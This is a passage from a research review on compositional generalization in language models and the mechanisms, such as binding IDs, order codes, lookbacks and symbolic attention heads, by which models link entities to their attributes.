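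*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, and *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) repeats the criticism that simple models can do well on it without combining parts in any interesting way. Lake and Baroni's follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested new arrangements of well-practiced words, such as "jump around right". The networks generalized considerably more than before, but not by consistent rules. Transformers later had similar trouble with COGS, a test in which models convert English sentences to logical form. They scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on unfamiliar ones, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

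In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a partial remedy, which they called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own word meanings and a few worked examples, so the network had to work out the rules for each one. This almost eliminated errors on new words in familiar structures, but the network still failed on longer outputs and new sentence structures. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) re-examined networks of this kind on 200 puzzles, scoring each puzzle separately, and concluded that they recombine parts without composing them, which limits them systematically.

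### New fillers

Today's best models nearly always cope with new names in a familiar kind of question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 136 questions that most people find easy and adds three variants of each. The variants rename people and objects, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture, but keep the logic the same. Eighteen models tried each of the resulting 544 questions six times.

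Kelly and colleagues compare ordinary single-try accuracy with a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all four versions right four times each. If $c_j$ of the six tries at version $j$ were correct, the score for the family of four versions is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

One wrong answer in the 24 tries lowers the strict score from 1 to 1/3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% and 63.0%, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 68.7% and 18.6%.

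Much of that drop is arithmetic, since any model that errs occasionally will rarely get sixteen answers right in a row. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, and it would have scored 77.4% if its failures on the four versions had been unrelated. So failing one version is a weak predictor of failing the others. Among the twelve best models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one version. These models evidently have the skill the question requires, but something about one version makes them fail.

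Different models often fail on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, in 78 of 108 tries, while the other three versions together caused only 11 failures. A procedure that worked equally well for any filler would not produce this pattern.

Not all of these failures concern binding. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading a picture, and on text-only families the nine best models had strict scores of 83–97%. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered riddle or accepted a false premise. In these cases, the distractor comes from the training data instead of the text. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so error rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on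 a single try, but nobody measured how consistent they are across the variants.

### New combinations

By 2025 the dispute had moved on to models that write out their reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues claimed that chain of thought mostly reproduces patterns from training and breaks down outside them. They trained small transformers from scratch on two operations. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply operations in sequence, writing the intermediate string before the answer.

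Two operations make four two-step sequences. Zhao and colleagues trained a language model on three of them and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy was 100% on the familiar sequences and 0.01% on the new one.

When the missing sequence was shift followed by shift, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string and then almost always gave a wrong answer. This suggests that they may have learned to apply ROT13 after any shift. Every training sequence that began with a shift had continued with ROT13, so this rule would have caused no mistakes in training and exactly these mistakes on the test. The experiment shows that a model may learn such a rule when nothing in its training contradicts it, but not that written reasoning cannot recombine familiar steps. The models quickly learned the missing sequence when further training included it at a rate of about 1.5 examples per 10,000.

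Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it doesn't settle the matter. With high probability,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ the largest possible loss, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails, and $\Delta$ the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. If the test sequences never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1, and the right-hand side is at least $2B$. The theorem then says only that the loss is below twice its maximum, which is compatible with perfect success.

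More varied practice gives a very different result. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on five operations that reverse, rotate or otherwise change strings of Greek letters. They removed one operation from all the multi-step examples, so that the model practiced it only by itself, much as SCAN's networks had practiced "jump", and then tested the model on longer chains. With "reverse" removed, a model that wrote out its steps got 87.1% of nine-step chains right, and one that went straight to the answer got 5.5%. Accuracy was lowest with "duplicate" removed, at 66.7% with written steps and 3.4% without.

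The larger number of operations in this training probably helped, because a rule about which operation always comes next would have fit the examples badly. The written steps probably helped too, because each one repeated the current string and the operations still to do, so the last step of a chain looked just like a one-step problem. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found a similar advantage on a sorting task, where a model trained to write its steps reached 92% accuracy outside the training distribution and one trained only on answers reached 18%. But on another task in the same study, both kinds of model failed, whatever the format of the steps.

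### Does practicing the parts suffice?

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what a model needs to practice in reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of giving the model worked solutions to imitate. They invented biographies with 39 relations, such as spouse and business partner. The model memorized some of the facts in training and found others in the prompt. A question such as "What is the occupation of the business partner of the new chief editor?" required both kinds of fact.

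Cheng and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model on worked solutions to questions that combine relations. It got 90.3% right when the chain of relations was familiar, 76.3% when familiar relations formed a new chain, and 18.4% when the chain included a relation that no training question had used. Recombination alone lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, so the 18.4% figure, which they emphasize, mainly reflects the unpracticed relations.

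The proposed alternative is to teach a model recall from memory and reading from the prompt separately, then apply reinforcement learning to combined questions. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning that follows training on worked solutions to combined questions, with results averaged over three training runs.

| Before reinforcement learning | New chain of practiced relations | Chain with an unpracticed relation |
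|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 66.3% | 48.8% |
| Combined questions | 67.5% | 31.5% |

Starting with separate skills clearly helps a model with an unpracticed relation, but makes no real difference to how well it recombines practiced ones. A model that had the separate skills but no practice at combining them got only 28.2% on new chains.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for data structures. In one task, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from 0. The correct result is [2, 5, 4, 3]. Reinforcement learning on single insertions and deletions brought little or no improvement on mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both single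 operations and sequences. In a pilot with software tools, training on requests that needed one function call also did not transfer well to requests that needed several.

These results fit with those of Liang and colleagues, whose model had practiced chaining the other four operations. Practice at combining some parts seems to help a model combine other parts much more than practice with parts in isolation does. This pattern may hold only for models that can write out their steps. In robotics, the gap between familiar and new combinations is still large, although the setting is quite different. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tested four models that control a robot arm. Their average success rates were 88.8–97.4% on combinations from their demonstrations and 2.0–50.9% on new combinations of the same skills.

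### Greater length

Longer problems still cause trouble even for models that recombine well. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on short chains and tested it on longer ones:

| Training chains | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
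| 3 steps | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | no | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

A model that gets 79.3% when going from three steps to nine has learned something that extends past its training length. But its errors increase faster than the number of steps. If each step had stayed as reliable as in the three-step chains, and any mistake spoiled the answer, the model would have solved about 98% of the nine-step chains, since $0.993^3 \approx 0.98$. Each step must therefore have become harder in the longer chains.

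Liang and colleagues prove that the loss on a chain of $T$ steps is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on its steps:

$$R_{\text{chain}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens per step, $B$ the largest possible loss, and $R_i$ the loss at step $i$ when every earlier step is correct. The proof also assumes that the text before each step contains everything needed for that step. When the researchers stopped the model from rewriting the remaining operations and current input at each step, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step chains, but by only about one percentage point on three-step chains. Restating the current values thus seems to matter most when there are many steps, though these experiments don't separate binding load from the other effects of length.

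Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings. The models failed completely on strings of three or five letters, adding or removing letters to get back to four. In another study, He and colleagues trained models on data structures of length 5–10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to longer problems than models trained to imitate worked solutions, but accuracy on sequences of operations still fell sharply as the problems grew. All of these models are small by current standards, so their scores can't be used to predict how GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

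### New structure

Each step in a chain needs only the result of the previous step. Other problems split into branches that later merge, so the solver has to find the results of two earlier computations and use each in the right place. To test this, He and colleagues used segment trees, which repeatedly divide a list of numbers into halves, summarize each half and then combine the summaries. After reinforcement learning on the separate operations, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was nearly perfect at each of them, but its accuracy at building whole trees soon fell to almost zero as the lists got longer. Training on whole trees, which meant the structure was no longer new to the model, helped a great deal, though accuracy still declined steeply with length.

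He and colleagues explain the failure with another bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the error rate on single operations and $C_T$ a factor that measures how badly the single-operation examples cover the situations that arise in a task of $T$ operations. Then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong final answer}] \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

At best, $C_T$ equals $T$, so a 1% error rate per operation guarantees a failure rate of at most 30% over 30 operations. A branching problem can have several possible next operations, which never happens in single-operation practice. In that case the bound guarantees nothing, and even a model with perfect accuracy on each operation might fail.

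Models did better at what He and colleagues call structural shift. They trained a model to build search trees and graphs, then tested it on more lopsided or more balanced trees and on denser or sparser graphs. It beat the untrained model on every kind, though by less on lopsided trees and sparse graphs. This is encouraging, but only the shape of the data changed, not the procedure, so the experiment is closer to a test of new fillers.

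The gains were small when the task required an additional skill, such as dividing points in two dimensions, and when the original task came as a story about patients booking appointments. A failure on the two-dimensional task is weak evidence about recombination, because one of the parts was new.

Outsiders can't run such an experiment on frontier models because they don't know which structures the training data contained. These models can clearly handle some new structures, given the advances in mathematics that Kelly and colleagues mention. But an impressive proof doesn't show how reliably a model handles other unfamiliar structures.

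### Correct answers by another route

A model may score perfectly even on new combinations for an uninteresting reason. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of functions and tested them on sequences not seen in training. Some models learned only from final answers, while others also learned from intermediate results.

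With functions that replaced each letter according to a random table, the models that gave only an answer got 0% on new sequences of functions, even sequences of only two. The models that wrote intermediate results were nearly perfect as long as the length stayed the same. With more ordinary functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, the answer-only models did well too.

They had not learned to compose. Many sequences of ordinary functions amount to the same function. Take "banana", keep the vowels and then find the most common letter, and the result is "a". Finding the most common letter first and then keeping the vowels also gives "a". Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences $F$ and $F'$ equivalent over a set of inputs $S$ if

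$$F(x) = F'(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

If two sequences $F$ and $F'$ give the same output on some inputs, a model that has learned $F$ can answer correctly on those inputs for $F'$ without combining the parts of $F'$. To test whether this explained correct answers on new sequences, the researchers grouped sequences that gave the same output on at least 1% of inputs and kept whole groups out of training. Accuracy on the held-out sequences was 4%, compared with 70% when every test sequence had another member of its group in the training data.

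The same thing happened in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Applying ROT13 and a shift to APPLE gives CCYRN in either order. Models that had practiced only one order got 100% of the answers right on the other, but none of their written solutions followed the order that the question specified. Someone who graded only the answers would have concluded that the models had passed a test of new combinations.

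Vegner and colleagues' distinction between systematic behavior and systematic representations therefore applies even when the test shares no wording with the training data. Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a combination as new only if it produces a function that no training combination produced. This standard is practical for six functions and a known training set, but they could apply it only roughly to realistic code. They trained the open model Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and barely improved otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply recognizing the names.

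## How do language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

A model can answer correctly without combining the parts of a problem, so researchers have also looked inside models for what links an entity to its attribute. Most of this work builds on Feng and Steinhardt's binding ID account. In their main task, the model is given a text in which "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer which city Bob lives in, the model has to find Bob's country and recall that Thailand's capital is Bangkok.

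By the time the model reaches "France" it has already processed "Alice", so it could store the whole fact at that position. Feng and Steinhardt propose that it stores something simpler, the country plus an abstract tag, and that it stores a matching tag with Alice. Alice and France get tag 0, while Bob and Thailand get tag 1. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. They write the activations for an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ with tag $k$ as sums:

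$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ stands for the content and $b$ for the tag. The entity's tag vector $b_E(1)$ need not equal the attribute's tag vector $b_A(1)$, as long as the later layers match the two.

### Replacing contents and moving positions

The account makes two predictions that Feng and Steinhardt tested on LLaMA-30b, a model from Meta. One is factorizability, which means that each activation contains only its own content and tag. Suppose the first pair in another text has Carol living in Italy. If the activations at "Italy" contain the fact that Carol lives there, using them to replace the activations at "France" in the original text should leave Alice without a country. If they contain only "Italy, tag 0", the model should now place Alice in Rome. The model's answers followed the second pattern. When the researchers replaced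 both the person and the country, the model answered questions about the new person with the new capital, and gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities when asked about the old one.

Position independence means that the model looks up the tag rather than the position in the text. The models in this study apply position information in every layer, as part of attention, so Feng and Steinhardt could change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people had almost no effect. Making a country appear later in the text made it a somewhat more likely answer to questions about either person, which shows a general preference for recent items rather than a change in binding.

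### Swapping the tags

A more direct test is to change the tags and leave the contents alone. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two attribute tags by averaging over 500 samples:

$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0) \approx \text{average of second attributes} - \text{average of first attributes}$$

The countries vary from sample to sample, so their contributions roughly cancel and the difference between the tags remains. Adding $\Delta_A$ at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should therefore swap the tags, and the model should answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. The same method works for the people's tags. Swapping both sets of tags should leave the model's answer unchanged, because Alice and France would then share tag 1.

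| Intervention | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length, at both | 97% | 100% |

These scores compare only the two candidate answers, after a correction for the model's preference for later items, so a score near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's city. The recovery in the fourth row is as important as the drop in the second and third, because an intervention that merely damaged the activations would do more damage when applied twice.

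Swapping tags also affects reasoning that depends on the binding. In a harder task, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, then asks which color Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b gave the original answer 73–79% of the time without intervention, 24–28% after one set of tags was swapped, and 71–77% after both were swapped.

### Do tags transfer between tasks?

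If the tags are abstract, tags from one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the capitals task with three pairs. They subtracted the differences between the task's tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added tag differences estimated from other tasks.

| Source of the tags | Typical sentence | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 88% |
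| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capitals of France and Thailand respectively. | 87% |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple. | 80% |
| Shapes | The square is green. | 71% |
| Biographies | a short description of each person's career | 47% |
| Random vectors | none | 31% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The parallel lists are a good test because no clause pairs a single person with a single country, so the tag can't simply mark words that appear in the same sentence. The biographies are a weak source, probably because the attribute takes up many tokens and the method edits only a few.

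The swaps worked in the Pythia and LLaMA families, and worked better in larger models. Linear combinations of tags also worked as tags if they were far enough apart. When two tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two people. This resembles the interference between Smolensky's overlapping roles. Feng and Steinhardt later worked with Stuart Russell on probes that read bindings from this subspace.

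However, language models do not always use binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task, the prompt listed options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" before giving a movie review. Tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, stored the letter itself with the option. A second prompt had the letters swapped. Copying the activations for the last part of "Negative" and the space after it from the second prompt into the first was almost enough to swap the answers. If the model had used binding IDs, this should have had no effect, because the word and its binding ID were the same in both prompts. Models in the same family can therefore store similar bindings in different ways.

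### A direction for order

In every text from Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments, the entities appear in the same order as their attributes, so the results would be the same whether the model marked each pair with a tag for that pair or a number for its position. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for a position number. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by the words "Box Z contains the". They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations at the box's letter in that last phrase. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order they were mentioned, whatever their letters.

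Moving the activation along this direction changed the answer in steps. One list contained coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Moving the activation for Box Z further in equal increments made the model answer stone, map, map, string, watch and then meat. It repeated the map and skipped the coat because each object corresponds to a range of values, and equal increments don't always land in successive ranges.

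The direction encodes the order of the boxes, not a token's position. Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifts every token without changing the order of the boxes. The value along the direction still followed that order and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. Matching order codes don't prove that the text links two things, because the codes of objects and boxes were still strongly correlated when the text said only that the coffee and Box Z were scattered around.

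### Identifier or order number?

A model could handle new pairings systematically whether it marked them with arbitrary identifiers or with counts. A number meaning "second" doesn't depend on content any more than an arbitrary label does, so a model that uses it can treat Ann with jam just as it treats Ann with pie. Identifiers and counts differ when the structure is new. In "Of jam and pie, Pete loves the second and Ann the first," Pete is the first person and pie is the second food. A model that counted people and foods separately and matched the numbers would wrongly pair Pete with jam. A model that assigned Pete's number to pie would pair them correctly, and it would then be using the number as an identifier.

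The important question is how an attribute gets its number. Dai and colleagues provide some evidence from lists in which seven objects share two, three or five boxes, so the count of objects differs from the count of boxes. An object's code still tended to be closer to its own box's code than to an arbitrary box's code.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) provides a sharper test of whether models track the order of names or the order of facts, using texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. Zhou compared the residual stream at the last token of a question about Carol with the averages for questions about second facts and third facts. It was closer to the second-fact average in 99.2% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 96.2% in both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models therefore seem to mark Carol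 by the position of her fact rather than the position of her name.

Zhou also showed that the number affects the answer. He averaged the change in the residual stream when a question switches from one fact to another, then added that average to a question about a new list of four facts with new names and foods. If the change meant "from the first fact to the second", a question about the first person should get the second person's food. Qwen gave the predicted answer 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%, compared with at most 0.01% for random changes of the same size. Given its low score, Llama may often find facts in other ways, such as by the name itself, which *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls perhaps the most intuitive mechanism.

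When each entity has several attributes, such as a home town and a current city, a model needs more than a single number to tell them apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B arrange such attributes in a grid, with one direction for the entity and another for the relation. If a text introduces Sean's home town and then his current city, the current city has relation number 2. When the researchers shuffled the order of these details for the second and third people, the relations largely kept their numbers. A decoder fitted to shuffled texts also predicted the numbers in unshuffled ones with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The number therefore works as an identifier, which a relation receives on its first mention and keeps when the order changes.

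The identifier still partly reflects the relation's meaning. In the same study, relations with similar meanings, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", had similar codes. A model would then be more likely to mix up two attributes when their relations were alike, whereas with a purely symbolic identifier this similarity would make no difference.

These results suggest that the tag starts as an order number and that the model partly uses it as an identifier. This is enough for new names and new pairings. Whether it is enough for new structures depends on the step that assigns the numbers, and sentences like the one about jam and pie would test that step directly.

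### Lookbacks, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model assigns and then uses such numbers. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if the character neither performed nor saw the action, so "unknown" would be the right answer if the question were about Bob and the cup.

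The central operation is called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the content to be retrieved, called the payload. The other, the pointer, moves to a later token. Attention at the later token compares the pointer with the available addresses, finds the match and copies the payload forward. The pointer supplies the query, the address the key and the payload the value.

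In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Prakash and colleagues found the following sequence for the story:

1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for Bob and the bottle carry the numbers "first character" and "first object".
2. In layers 33–38, the token "beer" carries copies of both numbers as its address. Its payload is a number of its own, "first drink".
3. By layer 34, pointer copies of "first character" and "first object" have moved from the question to the last token of the prompt. They match the address at "beer", and the last token receives "first drink".
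4. "First drink" then acts as a pointer in a second lookback. Between layers 52 and 56, the last token uses it to find the drink itself, and the model answers "beer".

The clearest evidence is for the second lookback. In one story, the answer to a question about Carla's cup is "coffee". In a second story, Carla and her cup come first, and she fills it with tea. Prakash and colleagues performed an interchange intervention, copying the residual stream at the last token from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the answer became "tea", so the vector already contained the drink. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is the first drink in the first story but is wrong for Carla in both. That makes sense only if the vector encoded "the first drink" and the remaining layers looked it up in the first story. The pattern was consistent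 across 80 pairs of stories.

For the first lookback, the researchers replaced the activations at the two drinks with those from the same story told in reverse order. This gave "beer" the numbers for second place, and in layers 33–38 the replacement changed the answer to the other drink. Changing the characters' and objects' numbers had the same effect, but only when the researchers froze the activations at the drinks. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same, as it did when Feng and Steinhardt swapped both sets of tags.

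These stories don't fully show how a drink gets its number. The first character always handles the first object and pours the first drink, so swapping the activations at the drinks would have the same effect whether "beer" carried the places of its character and object or only its own place in the order. Stories in which these orders differ would separate the two possibilities.

Prakash and colleagues found another lookback when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model tags that sentence and later uses the tag to retrieve information about Carla, so it can use the contents of her cup to answer questions about Bob. Because the story had only two characters, they could not determine exactly what that information is.

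The researchers chose models that were good at the task and analyzed only stories the model answered correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% on stories without observation and 92% on stories with it, while the 8B version scored 35% and 9%. The account therefore explains successes in capable models, and the smaller model's failures could come from any of the steps.

### Following an abstract rule

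The bindings so far come from sentences that name a relation, but *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies variables that come from a pattern. The model is given "hat sun hat", "pen cow pen" and "key dog", and has to supply the next word. The examples have the form ABA, so the answer is "key". If they had been "hat sun sun" and "pen cow cow", the form would be ABB and the answer would be "dog". The words are arbitrary, so only their arrangement determines the answer. Llama3-70B got 95% right after two examples.

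Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do the work, one after the other:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within an example. At the second "hat" they find the earlier "hat" and write down a variable, A, for a word that repeats the first.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, read the variables at the ends of the examples and predict that the next variable is also A.
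3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example and copy "key" to the output.

The researchers compared "hat sun hat" (ABA) with "sun hat hat" (ABB) to separate the effect of the variable from that of the word. Both end in "hat", but it plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Moving early activations at that last word from one context to the other pushed the model toward the other rule's answer, and the word alone cannot explain this because it was the same in both. The heads also attended to the words the account predicts. For instance, at the third word of an example, the abstraction heads attended mostly to the first word under ABA and to the second under ABB. Disabling the most important heads of any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas disabling the least important heads in the same layers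 had that effect only when almost all were disabled.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers ranked the heads by their effect on this same task, so disabling the top ones was bound to hurt performance. It confirms that the heads matter, but the evidence that they process variables comes from the other tests. Those results fit the claim well but not perfectly, because the outputs of the first two groups still carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates the three-stage procedure, and suggest that this information might explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter.

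Another network can solve a similar task differently. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two groups of heads. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the representation at the last position until the right word was in the part that determines the output.

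Li and Webb also varied how many words always played the same role in training. They then replaced the average vector for one role with that for the other and counted how often the answer switched to the opposite rule. This flip rate was 98% when any word could play either role, and near zero when every word had a fixed role. Yet both kinds of model scored near the maximum on test problems like those in training, so high scores on familiar problems could not be used to tell whether a model had an abstract variable. In a binding task with two entities and two attributes, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%.

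A plain network without attention reached flip rates of 100% on both tasks, so attention is a convenient way to bind but isn't required for these tasks. The same causal effect appeared in two very different architectures, which limits what such interventions can establish.

### Do these models have constituents that do causal work?

The tag swaps are strong evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the parts of a blended vector can't cause anything. They change which attribute goes with which entity without changing the entities or attributes themselves. The swaps use vectors averaged over many names, and they also work, though less well, on other kinds of sentence. Conversely, replacing "France" with "Italy" changes an attribute but keeps the pairing. Fodor and McLaughlin's claim is therefore false for the models and texts in these experiments.

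Addition alone lost the binding in Smolensky's example, but Feng and Steinhardt's tags can work by addition because each entity and attribute has its own token position, so the model never has to add Alice's vector to Bob's. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could again call these positions the registers of a Classical machine. Yang and colleagues regard their results as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that abstract reasoning needs symbol processing in some form, but as evidence against the view that such processing must be innate.

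Most of this evidence comes from templated sentences with only two to seven entities. Zhou's added vectors worked less well even in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, where Qwen gave the predicted answer 44.5% of the time and Llama 14.0%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in longer lists, retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle and models also rely on other mechanisms.

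## Do models use one binding mechanism or several?

Order numbers explain how a model finds the right item in a list of two or three pairs, but they only partly explain how it does so in longer lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to twenty groups and found that models also retrieve items in two other ways.

### Jam, ale or pie

Their test uses two texts with the same names and foods in different pairs:

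| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The researchers perform an interchange intervention at the last token, moving the residual stream from the second text into the original at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Left alone, the model answers "tea". After the intervention, the answer depends on what the inserted vector contained:

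- "Jam" means that it contained a place in the list. Ann came second in the second text, and the second food in the original is jam. This is the positional mechanism.
- "Ale" means that it contained the word from the question, "Ann", which the model then looked up in the original. This is the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer's own token, which the model followed to "pie" in the original, even though Pete is the one who loves pie there. This is the reflexive mechanism.

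A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer the reverse question, "Who loves tea?" The answer, Tim, comes before "tea" in the list, so the token "Tim" can't carry information about tea for a search to match. Instead, the model copies a pointer to Tim forward to "tea" as it reads the list. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer, moves it to the last token and follows it back to Tim.

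The model could also have said "pie" because the inserted vector already contained the answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the second text to a word absent from the original, such as "cod". Inserting the vector from the usual layer did not make the model say "cod", but inserting the vector from the next layer did. The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer, which had no target in the original text.

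An experiment that blocked attention in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, supports the same account. On questions that need the reflexive mechanism, accuracy fell to 6% when the word in the question could not attend to its earlier occurrence in the list. On questions that can use the lexical mechanism, accuracy stayed at 90% when the word in the question could not attend to any of the listed items. The lexical mechanism can search using the word alone, while the reflexive mechanism must first retrieve a pointer from the word's earlier occurrence.

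### How the three combine

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, including objects in boxes, musicians with instruments, and entries in a Python dictionary. All nine models did at least one of two main tasks, and two models did all ten. In lists of twenty groups, the positional mechanism almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that matched none of the three mechanisms were close to the group it pointed to, so the positional signal still gives an approximate location there.

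The 20% figure comes from an intervention that makes the three mechanisms disagree to show which one the model follows, so it doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary questions. In those, all three mechanisms point to the same group, and the model can answer correctly even if one is vague. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the group they both pointed to.

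The researchers describe the mixture with a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the candidate in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, which are 2, 1 and 3 in the example. $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on $i_P$, so groups near that place also gain some score. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive terms are therefore one-hot, meaning that each raises the score of a single group. The weights $w$ set the strength of each mechanism, and the lexical and reflexive weights take a separate value for each place in the list. The width of the bell curve also depends on the place:

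$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups, and the researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the weights to the model's behavior. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

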